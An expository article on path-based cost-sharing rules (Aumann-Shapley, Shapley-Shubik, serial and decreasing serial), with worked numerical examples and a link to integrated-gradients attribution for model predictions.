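# Serial cost sharing and the Aumann-Shapley rule: two paths for dividing a cost or explaining a prediction

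## The division problem and the role of a path

Cost sharing is the problem of dividing a joint cost among the parties whose demands cause it, such as towns that share a reservoir, cars and heavy lorries that share a road, or divisions of a firm that share a computer system. Under both the Aumann-Shapley rule and the serial rule, the demands grow hypothetically from zero to their final size, and each party pays the extra cost that the growth of its own demand causes along the way. The two rules differ in how the demands grow.

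Boyer, Moreaux and Truchon (2002), in *Partage des coûts et tarification des infrastructures*, a survey for Quebec's finance ministry, use a fictional gas pipeline as their running example. A trunk line runs from Montréal to Québec City, where it splits into one branch to the Saguenay region and another to the Beauce. The cost of each section grows with the square root of its capacity, since a pipe that carries twice the gas needs less than twice the wall material. At the survey's assumed demands, the network costs about $12.66 million. The cost of each branch is easy to assign because only one region uses it. The trunk, which all three regions depend on, accounts for about $8.06 million of the total.

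The list of demands is q = (q1, ..., qn), and the cost function C gives the total cost C(q) of meeting them, with C(0) = 0. A cost share is the part of C(q) that one demander pays, and the shares must add up to C(q). C also gives a cost for every smaller list of demands, including lists that nobody has asked for, and path rules use those costs.

Marginal-cost pricing, an economist's first instinct, charges every unit of demand i at the partial derivative of C in q_i, evaluated at the final point q. This derivative is the rate at which the total cost rises when q_i rises and the other demands stay fixed. The charges add up to the total cost when C is linear, but not in general. In the pipeline case, Boyer and colleagues find that they bring in $6.33 million, exactly half of the bill. This is because the cost grows with the square root of scale, so the last unit costs half as much as the average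 unit.

The parts can also add up to more than the total change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad, where spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the partial derivative of spending at the final point gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. The same paper points out that evaluating the derivatives at some other single point does not solve the problem in general.

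### Charging along a path

Path rules get around this by collecting marginal costs over the whole way from zero to q. A path is a route γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, that starts at γ(0) = 0, ends at γ(1) = q, and never lowers any demand. The share of demander i is

$$x_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

The first factor is the marginal cost of demand i at the current point on the path. The second, γ_i'(t), is the rate at which demand i is growing there. Their product is the rate at which i adds to the cost, and its integral is i's share. A demand that stays constant over part of the path is charged nothing for that part, however high its marginal cost.

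The shares add up for any route. By the chain rule, the rate at which total cost changes along the route is the sum, over all demanders, of marginal cost times speed. Adding the n integrals therefore gives

$$\sum_i x_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}\,C(\gamma(t))\,dt = C(q) - C(0) = C(q).$$

This is the gradient theorem of vector calculus, by which the integral of a gradient along a path depends only on the path's two endpoints. The total is therefore the same on every path, but the split between demanders generally changes with the path. A fixed cost, which is due even at zero demand, is not included in the integral and needs separate treatment. Boyer and colleagues report a proposal by Mirman, Samet and Tauman to divide it in proportion to the shares of the variable cost.

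### Why paths and not some other formula

Plenty of formulas add up without using a path. The case for paths rests on two requirements, and path rules meet both of them.

Additivity requires that if the cost function is a sum C1 + C2, say of pipe and pumping costs, each demander's share of the sum equals its share of C1 plus its share of C2. Path rules satisfy this because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.

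The dummy axiom requires a cost share of zero for any demand that never affects the cost. Path methods satisfy it because the marginal cost of such a demand is zero everywhere, so its integral along the path is also zero.

Dummy is a contestable principle, though it seems like common sense. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, contrast it with the principle that equal demands should pay equally, whatever they cost to serve. Postal services use both principles. They charge the same for a letter across town and a letter to a remote village, although the village letter costs more to deliver, but they charge more for international post than for domestic post. Dividing every bill in proportion to quantities is additive but violates Dummy, because a demander whose good costs nothing to supply still pays.

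Scaling all the marginal-cost charges at the final point by the same factor can make them cover the bill. Dummy still holds, because demands that add no cost still pay nothing, but Additivity fails. Suppose one account costs q1² and another costs q2, with both demands equal to 1. Dividing the accounts separately gives charges of 1 and 1. If they are divided together, the marginal charges are 2 and 1 against a bill of 2, and scaling turns them into 4/3 and 2/3.

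Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that any rule satisfying both Additivity and Dummy is an average of path rules. Conversely, every such average satisfies both requirements. The theorem assumes that the cost function is smooth and never falls when a demand rises, that shares are never negative, and that the paths never turn back, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) explain in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*. The average may run over infinitely many paths, as Friedman had noted in a working paper. The paths and their weights may depend on the demands q but not on the cost function.

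The whole-unit version of the theorem, which Moulin and Vohra credit to Wang (1999), is easier to picture. Suppose one user wants two units and another wants one. The units can be supplied one at a time in three orders, with the second user's unit coming first, second or last. Each order gives a rule in which whoever receives a unit pays the cost it adds. Every rule that satisfies Additivity and Dummy is a weighted average of these three.

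The path does not matter when the cost is a sum of separate costs, each depending on one demand alone. Sun and Sundararajan show that Additivity and Dummy then determine the division, and everyone pays for their own part. In the pipeline, this settles the cost of the branch lines, so the path can matter only for the trunk, where the demands interact.

### Three routes through one box

With two demands, the paths can be drawn in two dimensions. Suppose two firms build a cold store with a square floor. One firm needs a floor 2 metres on a side, the other needs a ceiling 4 metres high, and building costs $3,000 per cubic metre. The total cost is $3,000 × side² × height, or $48,000. The paths lie in a rectangle with the side of the floor on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 2, and the height on the vertical axis, from 0 to 4. Each path runs from the bottom left corner to the top right corner.

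The diagonal path is the straight line between those corners, and the Aumann-Shapley rule follows it. Both demands are always at the same fraction of their final values, so when the floor's side is half its final length, the ceiling is at half its final height. The integral assigns 32 to the firm that needs the floor and 16 to the firm that needs the height. The floor firm pays more because the volume depends on the square of the side.

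The Shapley-Shubik rule uses the edges of the box. One route runs along the bottom and then up the right side, meeting the floor demand in full before the height demand begins. The other runs up the left side and then along the top. Whoever comes second pays the whole 48, since neither floor nor height encloses anything without the other. The rule averages over all orders, which here gives 24 each.

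The serial path leaves the bottom left corner at 45 degrees because both demands rise at equal speed. It meets the right edge of the box at a side of 2 and a height of 2. The floor firm's demand is then met, so the path goes straight up to a height of 4. The cost up to the turn is 24, of which the floor firm pays 16 and the height firm 8. The height firm alone pays the remaining 24.

| Rule | Route | Floor firm | Height firm |
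|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | the diagonal | 32 | 16 |
| Shapley-Shubik | average over the two edge routes | 24 | 24 |
| Serial | equal speed, each stops when met | 16 | 32 |

All three rules satisfy Additivity and Dummy and collect 48 in total, but the floor firm pays twice as much under the diagonal path as under the serial rule.

The pipeline shows the same sensitivity. The Saguenay takes gas only in summer, while the trunk has to be large enough for winter, when the other two regions use most. On the diagonal, the winter peak sets the size of the trunk at every point, so the Saguenay pays $3.00 million for its own branch and nothing towards the trunk. Boyer and colleagues put its Shapley-Shubik share at $4.10 million. This share is higher because in some orders the Saguenay arrives before Québec City, the largest user. The trunk is not yet sized for Québec City's winter demand,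 so the Saguenay's summer gas requires extra capacity.

Sun and Sundararajan link the diagonal to the edges by cutting the box into a fine grid and averaging over random walks that climb along the grid lines. As the grid gets finer, the walks concentrate around the diagonal, and for reasonably smooth cost functions the average tends to the Aumann-Shapley shares. They also prove that the two rules agree for all starting and final values only if the function is a sum of one-variable terms and products in which no variable is squared or raised to a higher power. The rules differ in the cold store because the floor variable is squared.

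### Where the three rules came from

The Shapley-Shubik rule is the oldest. Lloyd Shapley published his formula for dividing the gains of a cooperative game in 1953. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls proposing in 1962 that a firm with decentralised decisions could use Shapley's axioms to assign costs and set internal prices.

Robert Aumann and Shapley followed in 1974 with a theory of games that have a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) credits Billera, Heath and Raanan with turning that theory into a pricing method, which treats every small unit of demand as a player. When everyone wants the same good, the result is average-cost pricing, in which each unit costs the same.

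The serial rule came later. Boyer and colleagues trace the single-good version to Shenker in 1990, and Moulin and Shenker first analyzed it extensively in *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992). In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin treat it alongside the other two rules for goods that differ. Their serial path is the one in the cold-store picture.

Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, connects the three rules to rationing, an older and simpler problem in which the supply is too small to meet everyone's claims. As the supply grows until all claims are met, the amounts people hold trace a path. Under proportional rationing, everyone always holds the same fraction of their claim, so the path is the diagonal. Uniform rationing gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed, and this produces the serial path. Random priority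 draws an order and meets each claim in full before the next, so the path follows the edges of the box. Someone who already has a settled view on how to share a scarce good therefore has at least a starting point for choosing a path.

### The same integral for a prediction

The path formula does not require C to be a cost. If C is a predictive model and the inputs move from a reference point, the baseline, to their actual values, the integral assigns each input feature a part of the change in the prediction, called its attribution. In the example of the firm that buys abroad, the straight line from the old values to the new ones assigns 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to the true change of 86. For machine-learning models, this straight-line method is called integrated gradients.

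Lundstrom and colleagues warn that Friedman's theorem does not carry over unchanged to model predictions. Costs never fall when demands rise, but a model's output can fall when an input rises, and attributions can be negative. A method can therefore satisfy the corresponding requirements without being an average of paths along which each input moves in only one direction. The adding-up property still holds, because it needs only the gradient theorem.

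In both uses, someone has to choose the path. Additivity and Dummy don't determine which one, because every path satisfies them. Friedman and Moulin distinguish the three rules by adding requirements on how shares should respond to a change of units or a larger demand, and on what shares should look like when everyone wants the same good. The choice of path depends on which of these requirements the user is willing to give up.

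## Computing serial shares when everyone wants the same good

Serial shares are easiest to compute for a homogeneous good, where everyone wants the same thing and the cost depends only on the total amount. Let c(y) be the cost of supplying y units in total, so C(q) = c(q1 + ... + qn). At any point on a path, the marginal cost is then the same for every demander. The path only determines who receives units when that cost is low and who receives them when it is high.

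Demanders drop out of the serial path once their demands are met. Those who remain receive units at the same rate and marginal cost, so they pay equal amounts. The path integral therefore reduces to a short procedure, which Moulin and Shenker set out in 1992.

First, sort the demands so that q1 ≤ q2 ≤ ... ≤ qn. Next, find the total supplied at the moment each demander drops out. When demander i drops out, everyone with a smaller demand already has what they asked for, and the other n − i + 1 demanders, including i, each hold q_i. The total at that moment is

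$$q^i = q_1 + \dots + q_{i-1} + (n-i+1)\,q_i ,$$

where the raised i is a label and not a power, and q^0 = 0. Finally, take the cost added between each total and the next, and split it equally among those who had not yet dropped out. Demander i pays

$$x_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{c(q^k) - c(q^{k-1})}{n-k+1} .$$

Suppose three farms want 1, 2 and 3 units of water from a shared well. Pumping gets harder as the water level falls, and pumping y units costs c(y) = y² in total, so the farms owe 36 together. The intermediate totals are 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

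| Units supplied | Cost added | Who pays | Each pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 9 | all three farms | 3 |
| 3 to 5 | 16 | the farms that want 2 and 3 | 8 |
| 5 to 6 | 11 | the farm that wants 3 | 11 |

The serial shares are 3, 3 + 8 = 11, and 3 + 8 + 11 = 22. Average-cost pricing charges 36/6 = 6 for every unit, so the farms pay 6, 12 and 18. Compared with average-cost pricing, the serial rule halves the smallest farm's bill, lowers the middle farm's by 1 and raises the largest farm's by 4.

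### The straight line gives average-cost pricing

The path integral shows why the Aumann-Shapley rule reduces to average-cost pricing for a homogeneous good. Let Q be the sum of the demands. At time t on the diagonal path, demander i holds t·q_i, the total is tQ, and the marginal cost is c'(tQ) for everyone. Demander i receives units at the constant speed q_i, and therefore pays

$$x_i = q_i \int_0^1 c'(tQ)\,dt = q_i\,\frac{c(Q)}{Q} .$$

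The integral is the average cost of a unit, whatever the shape of c.

Sudhölter (1998) points out in *Axiomatizations of Game Theoretical Solutions for One-Output Cost Sharing Problems* that average-cost pricing uses only the demands and the total cost, while the serial rule uses the demands and the cost function at n points. The farms can compute average-cost shares from their demands and a single bill for 36. For serial shares they also need to know the cost of 3 units and of 5 units, amounts they may never have pumped. Someone has to estimate these costs, and an error moves money between the farms. If an engineer puts the cost of 3 units at 12 instead of 9, the shares become 4, 10.5 and 21.5.

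### Economies of scale reverse the comparison

Suppose instead that the farms share a supply pipe with cost c(y) = √y, the same shape as in the Quebec pipeline. The first units are now the most expensive. The costs at the three intermediate totals are about 1.73, 2.24 and 2.45.

| Cost function | Rule | Wants 1 | Wants 2 | Wants 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y² | serial | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| y² | average-cost | 6 | 12 | 18 |
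| √y | serial | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| √y | average-cost | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

With the pipe, the smallest farm pays about 40% more under the serial rule than under average-cost pricing. Its serial share is c(n·q1)/n, so for each unit it pays the average cost at an output of n·q1, which is never more than the actual output Q. The smallest demander therefore pays less under the serial rule if average cost rises with output, as it does for the well, and more if average cost falls, as it does for the pipe. The two rules give the same shares when every unit costs the same.

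The serial rule splits the cost of the early units equally among all users, which helps small users only when those units are cheaper than later ones.

### Larger demands do not affect smaller shares

If the largest farm sharing the well wants 10 units instead of 3, the total cost rises from 36 to 169. Under average-cost pricing, the price per unit rises from 6 to 13, so the smallest farm pays 13 instead of 6 although it still wants one unit. Under serial cost sharing, the intermediate totals are now 3, 5 and 13. The first two are unchanged, so the smallest farm still pays 3 and the middle one still pays 11. The largest farm pays the remaining 155.

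This always happens because the share x_i contains only the totals q^1 to q^i, and each total q^k contains only the k smallest demands. The demands above q_i can therefore change without affecting demander i's share, as long as none of them falls below q_i.

The serial rule shields small users from the demands of larger ones, but a small user's demand can still raise larger users' shares. If the smallest farm doubles its demand from 1 to 2 while the others still want 2 and 3, the middle farm's share rises from 11 to 12 and the largest farm's from 22 to 25.

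Shares also depend on the number of demanders, n. If a fourth farm that wants 10 units joins the original three, the first intermediate total rises from 3 to 4 and the smallest farm pays 16/4 = 4. The smallest farm would pay the same if the fourth farm wanted any other amount of at least 1 unit.

A user's serial share doesn't depend on demands larger than its own, so under economies of scale, small users don't benefit when larger users demand more. When the largest demand on the pipe rises from 3 to 10, average-cost pricing lowers the smallest farm's bill from 0.41 to 0.28 because the extra volume makes every unit cheaper, but the farm's serial share stays at 0.58.

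### A cap on each share

If the cost function is convex, meaning that marginal cost never falls as output grows, demander i's serial share is at most c(n·q_i)/n. Demander i would pay this amount if all n demanders had asked for q_i and split the cost equally.

To see why, let s be the amount that each remaining demander holds at some point on the serial path. Those who have dropped out hold less than s or exactly s, so the total supplied so far, T(s), is at most n·s. Demander i pays the marginal cost c'(T(s)) as s goes from 0 to q_i. A convex c has a marginal cost that never falls, so c'(T(s)) is at most c'(ns), and

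$$x_i = \int_0^{q_i} c'(T(s))\,ds \;\le\; \int_0^{q_i} c'(ns)\,ds = \frac{c(nq_i)}{n} .$$

For the farms that want 1, 2 and 3 units from the well, the caps are 9/3 = 3, 36/3 = 12 and 81/3 = 27. The serial shares of 3, 11 and 22 are all within these caps. Under average-cost pricing, the smallest farm pays 6, twice its cap. If the largest farm's demand rises to 10, the middle farm also pays more than its cap of 12, with a charge of 26.

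The integral also gives a lower limit. While demander i is still being served, the total T(s) is at least s, because i alone accounts for that much. With convex costs, i therefore pays at least c(q_i), the cost of supplying i alone. The farms would pay 1, 4 and 9 if each had the well to itself. Together, the two limits mean every farm bears some of the extra cost of sharing a well with rising costs, but none pays more than it would if all the others demanded as much as it does.

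When the cost function is concave, so that marginal cost never rises, both inequalities reverse. The cap becomes a floor, and the cost of being supplied alone becomes the ceiling. The smallest farm on the pipe pays exactly its floor, 0.58, while average-cost pricing charges it 0.41. De Frutos (1998), in *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing under Economies of Scale*, calls this floor the unanimity cost bound and credits the idea to Moulin. She argues that a small user who pays less than the floor is paying too little, at the expense of the largest user.

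### Starting from the largest demand

This complaint led de Frutos to a different serial rule. With economies of scale, each demander saves the others money. De Frutos argues that the savings should go to the largest demanders because they do the most to create them.

The paper's example has a cost function of √y and demands of 3, 9 and 18. Under average-cost pricing, the three users pay about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0 less than they would alone, so the user with the largest demand saves the least.

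The decreasing serial rule works down from the largest demand. The largest demander pays c(n·q_n)/n, an equal share of the cost if everyone wanted q_n. The rule then takes the cost of supplying q_n to the largest demander and q_{n−1} to each of the other n − 1 users. It subtracts the largest demander's payment, and the next largest demander pays 1/(n − 1) of the rest. The rule continues down the list in the same way. In the example, the largest user pays √54/3, or about 2.45. The middle user pays (√36 − 2.45)/2, or about 1.78. The smallest pays the remaining 1.25 of the total of 5.48.

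| Shares with c(y) = √y | Wants 3 | Wants 9 | Wants 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if supplied alone | 1.73 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| Average-cost pricing | 0.55 | 1.64 | 3.29 |
| Serial rule | 1.00 | 1.79 | 2.69 |
| Decreasing serial rule | 1.25 | 1.78 | 2.45 |

In the table, the ordinary serial rule saves the three users 0.73, 1.21 and 1.56, from the smallest demander to the largest. With concave costs, a larger demander always saves at least as much money as a smaller one, because each further unit on the serial path costs no more than it would if its recipient were supplied alone. De Frutos also objects that this rule gives the smallest demander the largest saving, which is true here only as a percentage of the cost of being supplied alone, where the savings are 42%, 40% and 37%. The decreasing rule reverses that order, with savings of 28%, 41% and 42%.

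Each user's share now depends only on their own demand and on any larger demands, so a change in one user's demand can affect the shares of smaller users but not those of larger users.

The decreasing rule also corresponds to a route, but one that overshoots the two smaller demands. All three demands rise together to 18, then the two smaller ones fall together to 9, and the smallest continues alone to 3. As a demand falls, its user gets a refund at the marginal cost of the units given up. Path rules do not allow a demand to fall along the way. Because of the detour, the calculation needs the costs of 54 and 36 units, although the users want only 30 in total. When marginal costs rise, the refunds can also exceed the payments. For the farms at the well, the decreasing shares are −2, 11 and 27, so the smallest farm receives money for taking water. *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing* (Hougaard and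 Østerdal, 2007) notes that the rule guarantees non-negative shares only for concave costs.

Even with concave costs, a small user can pay more than it would alone. De Frutos gives the case of two users who want 50 and 3 units at a cost of √y. The larger user pays 5 and the smaller pays 2.28, although supplying the smaller user alone would cost 1.73. If the smaller user wants 7 units, it pays about 2.5, slightly less than the 2.6 it would pay alone. Adding a third user who wants 10 units can also solve the problem, since the user who wants 3 then pays 1.71. De Frutos considers the failure serious because users share to save money, and recommends the rule only when users cannot supply themselves, as with electricity lines or a water system, or when their demands are similar, as with neighbours on an estate who share a gardener.

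Besides this fairness argument, the 1998 paper makes a case based on how people choose their demands. Hougaard and Østerdal give the rule a foundation that does not involve such behaviour. They consider rules that are continuous in the cost function and never charge a larger demander less than a smaller one, and prove that only the decreasing serial rule meets three further requirements:

- Separable Costs: if every unit costs the same, everyone pays that amount for each unit.
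- Additivity, as defined in the previous section.
- Plateau Cost, which concerns a cost that rises by 1 per unit up to a level t and then stays flat. If n demands as large as the largest would reach the plateau, the largest demander pays t/n. The others then divide the rest by the same rule, with the plateau lowered to allow for the largest demand and an equal adjustment to each share so that the total adds up.

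The ordinary serial rule satisfies Separable Costs and Additivity, so Plateau Cost separates the two rules. Moulin and Shenker (1994), in *Average Cost Pricing versus Serial Cost-Sharing*, had characterised the ordinary rule with the Free Lunch axiom instead of Plateau Cost. Free Lunch requires that a demander pay nothing if n demands of the same size as theirs would cost nothing.

Hougaard and Østerdal defend Plateau Cost by arguing that average cost falls with output, so the whole group benefits from a large total demand. Suppose, for example, that a service costs $1 per unit for the first 10 units and nothing after that, and that one user wants 10 units and the other wants none. Under the ordinary serial rule, the user who wants the service pays $10. Under the decreasing rule, each pays $5, even the one who wants nothing. Sudhölter lists the principle that people with zero demand pay nothing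 among the well-known and intuitively justified properties of a cost sharing rule. Average-cost pricing and the ordinary serial rule both satisfy it.

### What each rule treats as fair

Average-cost pricing is based on the idea that identical units should have the same price, no matter who bought them or who pushed the cost up. If one farm's demand drives up the price of water, every user pays the higher price, and if one user's volume lowers a pipe's cost per unit, everyone shares the saving. This suits a group that regards the total as a joint undertaking.

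The serial rule assumes that all demanders have an equal claim to the technology. Each has the same right to the first units, whether those are cheap or expensive, and no one pays more because someone else wants more than they do. The argument for the rule is strongest when unit costs rise with output, since a small user can reasonably object to paying for a neighbour's larger demand. It is weaker with economies of scale, because the neighbour's larger demand does the small user no harm, and the small user gets none of the savings from it.

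Under the decreasing rule, the largest user pays an equal share of what the total cost would be if every user wanted as much as the largest does. The others' actual demands don't affect this share. With economies of scale, the largest user pays less than under the ordinary serial rule or average-cost pricing, but a small user can pay more than they would alone. When marginal costs rise, the largest user pays more than under those two rules. At the well, the largest farm pays 27 of the 36 owed, compared with 22 under the ordinary serial rule and 18 under average-cost pricing.

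Both serial rules divide costs by counting demanders, while average-cost pricing counts units. If one demander at the well is a village of two hundred people and another is a single household, the serial rule still gives each an equal part of the cheap early water. Whether that is fair depends on whether the claim to the water belongs to the village or to each villager, which the cost function does not determine.

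## Computing serial shares when the goods differ

When demanders want different goods, no single total determines the cost, and one demander's marginal cost can be far above another's. The sorted formula for the well no longer applies, but the path behind it still does. Friedman and Moulin extend the serial rule by keeping that path. If t is the level that the rising demands have reached, demander i holds

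$$\gamma_i(t) = \min(t, q_i).$$

With demands of 1, 2 and 3, for example, the holdings at t = 1.5 are 1, 1.5 and 1.5.

Demand i grows at speed 1 while t is below q_i and at speed 0 afterwards. The general path formula then gives

$$x_i = \int_0^{q_i} \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}\big(\min(t,q_1),\dots,\min(t,q_n)\big)\,dt .$$

The level t is a number of units, so "equal speed" is undefined until someone chooses a unit for each good, and the shares depend on that choice.

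The Aumann-Shapley share has a similar form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for explaining model predictions, gives it for any starting point. When the path starts at zero, it is

$$x_i = q_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(\alpha q)\,d\alpha .$$

Under both rules, good i's share is its quantity times its average marginal cost. The Aumann-Shapley rule averages the marginal cost over the straight line from zero to q. The serial rule averages it only over the part of its path where demand i grows, so later changes in the marginal cost of good i don't affect i's share.

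### Back to the sorted formula

For a homogeneous good, the integral gives the sorted formula again. The marginal cost is then c'(T(t)) for everyone, where T(t) is the sum of all the holdings at level t. Sort the demands and set q_0 = 0. While t goes from q_{k−1} to q_k, there are n − k + 1 demands still growing, so T rises n − k + 1 times as fast as t. It starts the segment at the intermediate total q^{k−1} and ends it at q^k. Hence

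$$\int_{q_{k-1}}^{q_k} c'(T(t))\,dt = \frac{c(q^k)-c(q^{k-1})}{n-k+1}.$$

Adding the contributions of segments 1 to i gives the share from the previous section. For the middle farm at the well, the first segment contributes the integral of 6t from 0 to 1, which is 3, and the second contributes the integral of 2(1 + 2t) from 1 to 2, which is 8. The total is 11, as before.

The equal split in each segment came from the goods' common marginal cost. When the goods differ, the cost that a segment adds is still the difference between two values of C, but dividing it requires the marginal cost of each good along the segment. In the cold store, both demands grow by 2 metres in the first segment, but the floor firm pays twice as much as the height firm for that segment.

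### Working through the segments

With sorted demands, the path is a chain of straight segments. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, lists its corners as (q1, q1, ..., q1), then (q1, q2, ..., q2), and so on up to q. The calculation follows the chain:

1. Sort the demands from smallest to largest.
2. On the current segment, integrate the marginal cost of each good whose demand is still growing. Each integral goes on that demander's bill.
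3. At the corner, fix the completed demand at its final value, drop its owner from the calculation, and start the next segment with the others.

The charges within a segment must add up to the cost difference between its two corners, which is a useful check.

Suppose three firms order a shared container at a cost of 1 per cubic metre. One needs a length of 1 metre, another a width of 2 metres and the third a height of 3 metres. The cost function is C = x1·x2·x3, and the bill is 6. The corners of the path are (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3), where the costs are 1, 4 and 6.

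In the first segment, all three dimensions equal t, so each has a marginal cost of t², and each firm pays the integral of t² from 0 to 1. In the second, the length stays at 1 while the width and height equal t. The width and height each have a marginal cost of t, so each of their two firms pays the integral of t from 1 to 2. In the third, only the height grows, at a marginal cost of 1 × 2 = 2.

| Segment | Cost added | Length firm | Width firm | Height firm |
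|---|---|---|---|---|
| t from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| t from 1 to 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| t from 2 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Serial share | 6 | 0.33 | 1.83 | 3.83 |

The Aumann-Shapley rule charges each firm 2. At a fraction α of the way along the diagonal, each dimension adds to the cost at the rate 6α², whatever its final size, and the integral of 6α² from 0 to 1 is 2. The Shapley-Shubik rule also charges each firm 2, because the firm that comes last pays the whole 6 and each firm comes last equally often.

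There is a good case for equal thirds, since no container exists without all three dimensions. The serial rule instead divides the cost of the first cubic metre equally and assigns the rest to the firms that wanted more than 1 metre. Its weak point is that the length firm pays nothing more once its own demand is met at 1 metre, even though the marginal cost of length rises from 1 to 6 as the other two dimensions grow. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a firm should pay more when other firms' demands make its own more costly.

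With two goods, a cost of C = x1·x2 and demands of 1 and 3, the serial rule first raises both demands together to (1, 1), and each demander pays 0.5. The second demand then grows alone from 1 to 3 at a marginal cost of 1, so the second demander pays 2 more. The serial shares are 0.5 and 2.5, and the Aumann-Shapley shares are 1.5 and 1.5.

Often nobody has a formula for C, only a program or an engineer who can work out the cost of any list of demands. The path then has to advance in small steps. Each step raises one demand a little, and the owner of that demand pays the extra cost, as in the whole-unit paths of Moulin and Vohra. In the two-good example with steps of 0.1, the first demander pays 0.45 if its demand rises first in each round and 0.55 if it rises second. Averaging the two orders gives exactly 0.5 here, and for other smooth cost functions the error shrinks with the step size. Moulin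 and Vohra also cite a result that, under an additive rule with non-negative shares, only the costs of lists that do not exceed q in any good can affect the shares, so no other costs need to be computed.

### When the two rules agree

The two rules agree when costs are separate, because every path then gives the same shares, and when all demands are equal, because the serial path is then the diagonal. Suppose the cost is a sum of parts that each depend on only some of the goods. By Additivity and Dummy, each part can be divided separately among the demanders of its goods, so the rules can disagree only on parts that involve unequal demands.

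With two goods, the size of the disagreement has an exact expression. Let the demands be a for good 1 and b for good 2, with a smaller than b. Demander 1 pays only while good 1 grows, so its share depends on how much of good 2 is present at each level u of good 1. On the serial path that amount is u, and on the diagonal it is the larger amount bu/a. The Aumann-Shapley share of demander 1 therefore exceeds its serial share by

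$$\int_0^a \left[\frac{\partial C}{\partial q_1}\Big(u,\tfrac{b}{a}u\Big)-\frac{\partial C}{\partial q_1}(u,u)\right]du=\int_0^a\!\int_u^{bu/a}\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial q_1\,\partial q_2}(u,v)\,dv\,du .$$

This is Green's theorem, which turns an integral around the edge of a region into an integral over its inside. The region is the triangle between the two paths, with corners at (0, 0), (a, a) and (a, b) and an area of a(b − a)/2. The function integrated over it is the mixed second derivative of the cost, the rate at which more of one good raises the marginal cost of the other. Both rules divide the same total cost, so demander 2's share differs by the same amount in the opposite direction.

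For C = x1·x2, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so its integral over the triangle between the two paths equals the triangle's area. At demands of 1 and 3, that area is 1 × 2/2 = 1, which matches the difference between the first agent's Aumann-Shapley share of 1.5 and serial share of 0.5. In the cold store, with costs in thousands of dollars, the mixed derivative is 6 times the side of the floor. Its integral over the triangle is 16, the difference between the floor firm's Aumann-Shapley share of 32 and its serial share of 16.

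If the mixed derivative is positive, each good makes the other more expensive to supply, and the smaller demander pays less under the serial rule than under the Aumann-Shapley rule. If it is negative, each good makes the other cheaper to supply, and the smaller demander pays more. For a homogeneous good the mixed derivative is c'', which is positive for the well and negative for the pipe, so the triangle also explains why the comparison with average-cost pricing reversed between the two.

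The difference also depends on how unequal the demands are. When the mixed derivative is constant and b is fixed, the difference is largest at a = b/2 and disappears as a approaches 0 or b. If a is very small compared with b, the serial path and the diagonal both run close to the edge route that meets the small demand in full first.

Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, compare paths for explaining predictions using Stokes' theorem, which extends Green's theorem to surfaces in space. They show why the Shapley-Shubik rule gives the same result as the diagonal path for a product of two variables. The rule's two routes along the edges enclose equal areas on opposite sides of the diagonal, so their differences from the diagonal path cancel when the mixed derivative is constant. When demands are unequal, the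 serial path lies on only one side of the diagonal, so its difference does not cancel.

With three or more goods, the region between the paths is a surface, and the difference in demander i's share involves the mixed derivatives of good i with every other good. The resulting terms can have opposite signs because, compared with the diagonal, the serial path fills smaller demands earlier and larger ones later. In the container example, the width firm faces more length but less height while its own demand grows, so its share changes only from 2 under Aumann-Shapley to 1.83 under serial cost sharing. The length firm faces less of both other dimensions, and its share falls by 1.67.

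Friedman shows that the serial rule and the Aumann-Shapley rule are each the only additive and consistent way to extend their two-demander version to more demanders. Roughly, a rule is consistent if settling one demander's part of the problem doesn't change how the rule treats the others.

### Sharing a cost by rationing a supply

Moulin's correspondence between cost sharing and rationing gives another way to compute and compare the rules. Suppose the claims are 1 and 3, and the supply rises from 1 to 4.

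| Supply | Proportional | Equal amounts up to the claim | Random priority, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 and 2.25 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

For a homogeneous good, the differences between successive rows give the division of each unit. Under equal amounts, the two claimants split each of the first two units equally, and the larger claimant receives all of the third and fourth. The corresponding cost-sharing rule charges each claimant for the fraction of each unit it receives. At the well, where c(y) = y², the four units cost 1, 3, 5 and 7. Under equal amounts, the smaller claimant pays 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, its serial share. Proportional rationing gives it a quarter of every unit, so it pays 4, the average-cost share. Under random priority it receives half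 of the first unit and half of the last, so it pays 0.5 + 3.5 = 4, the Shapley-Shubik share.

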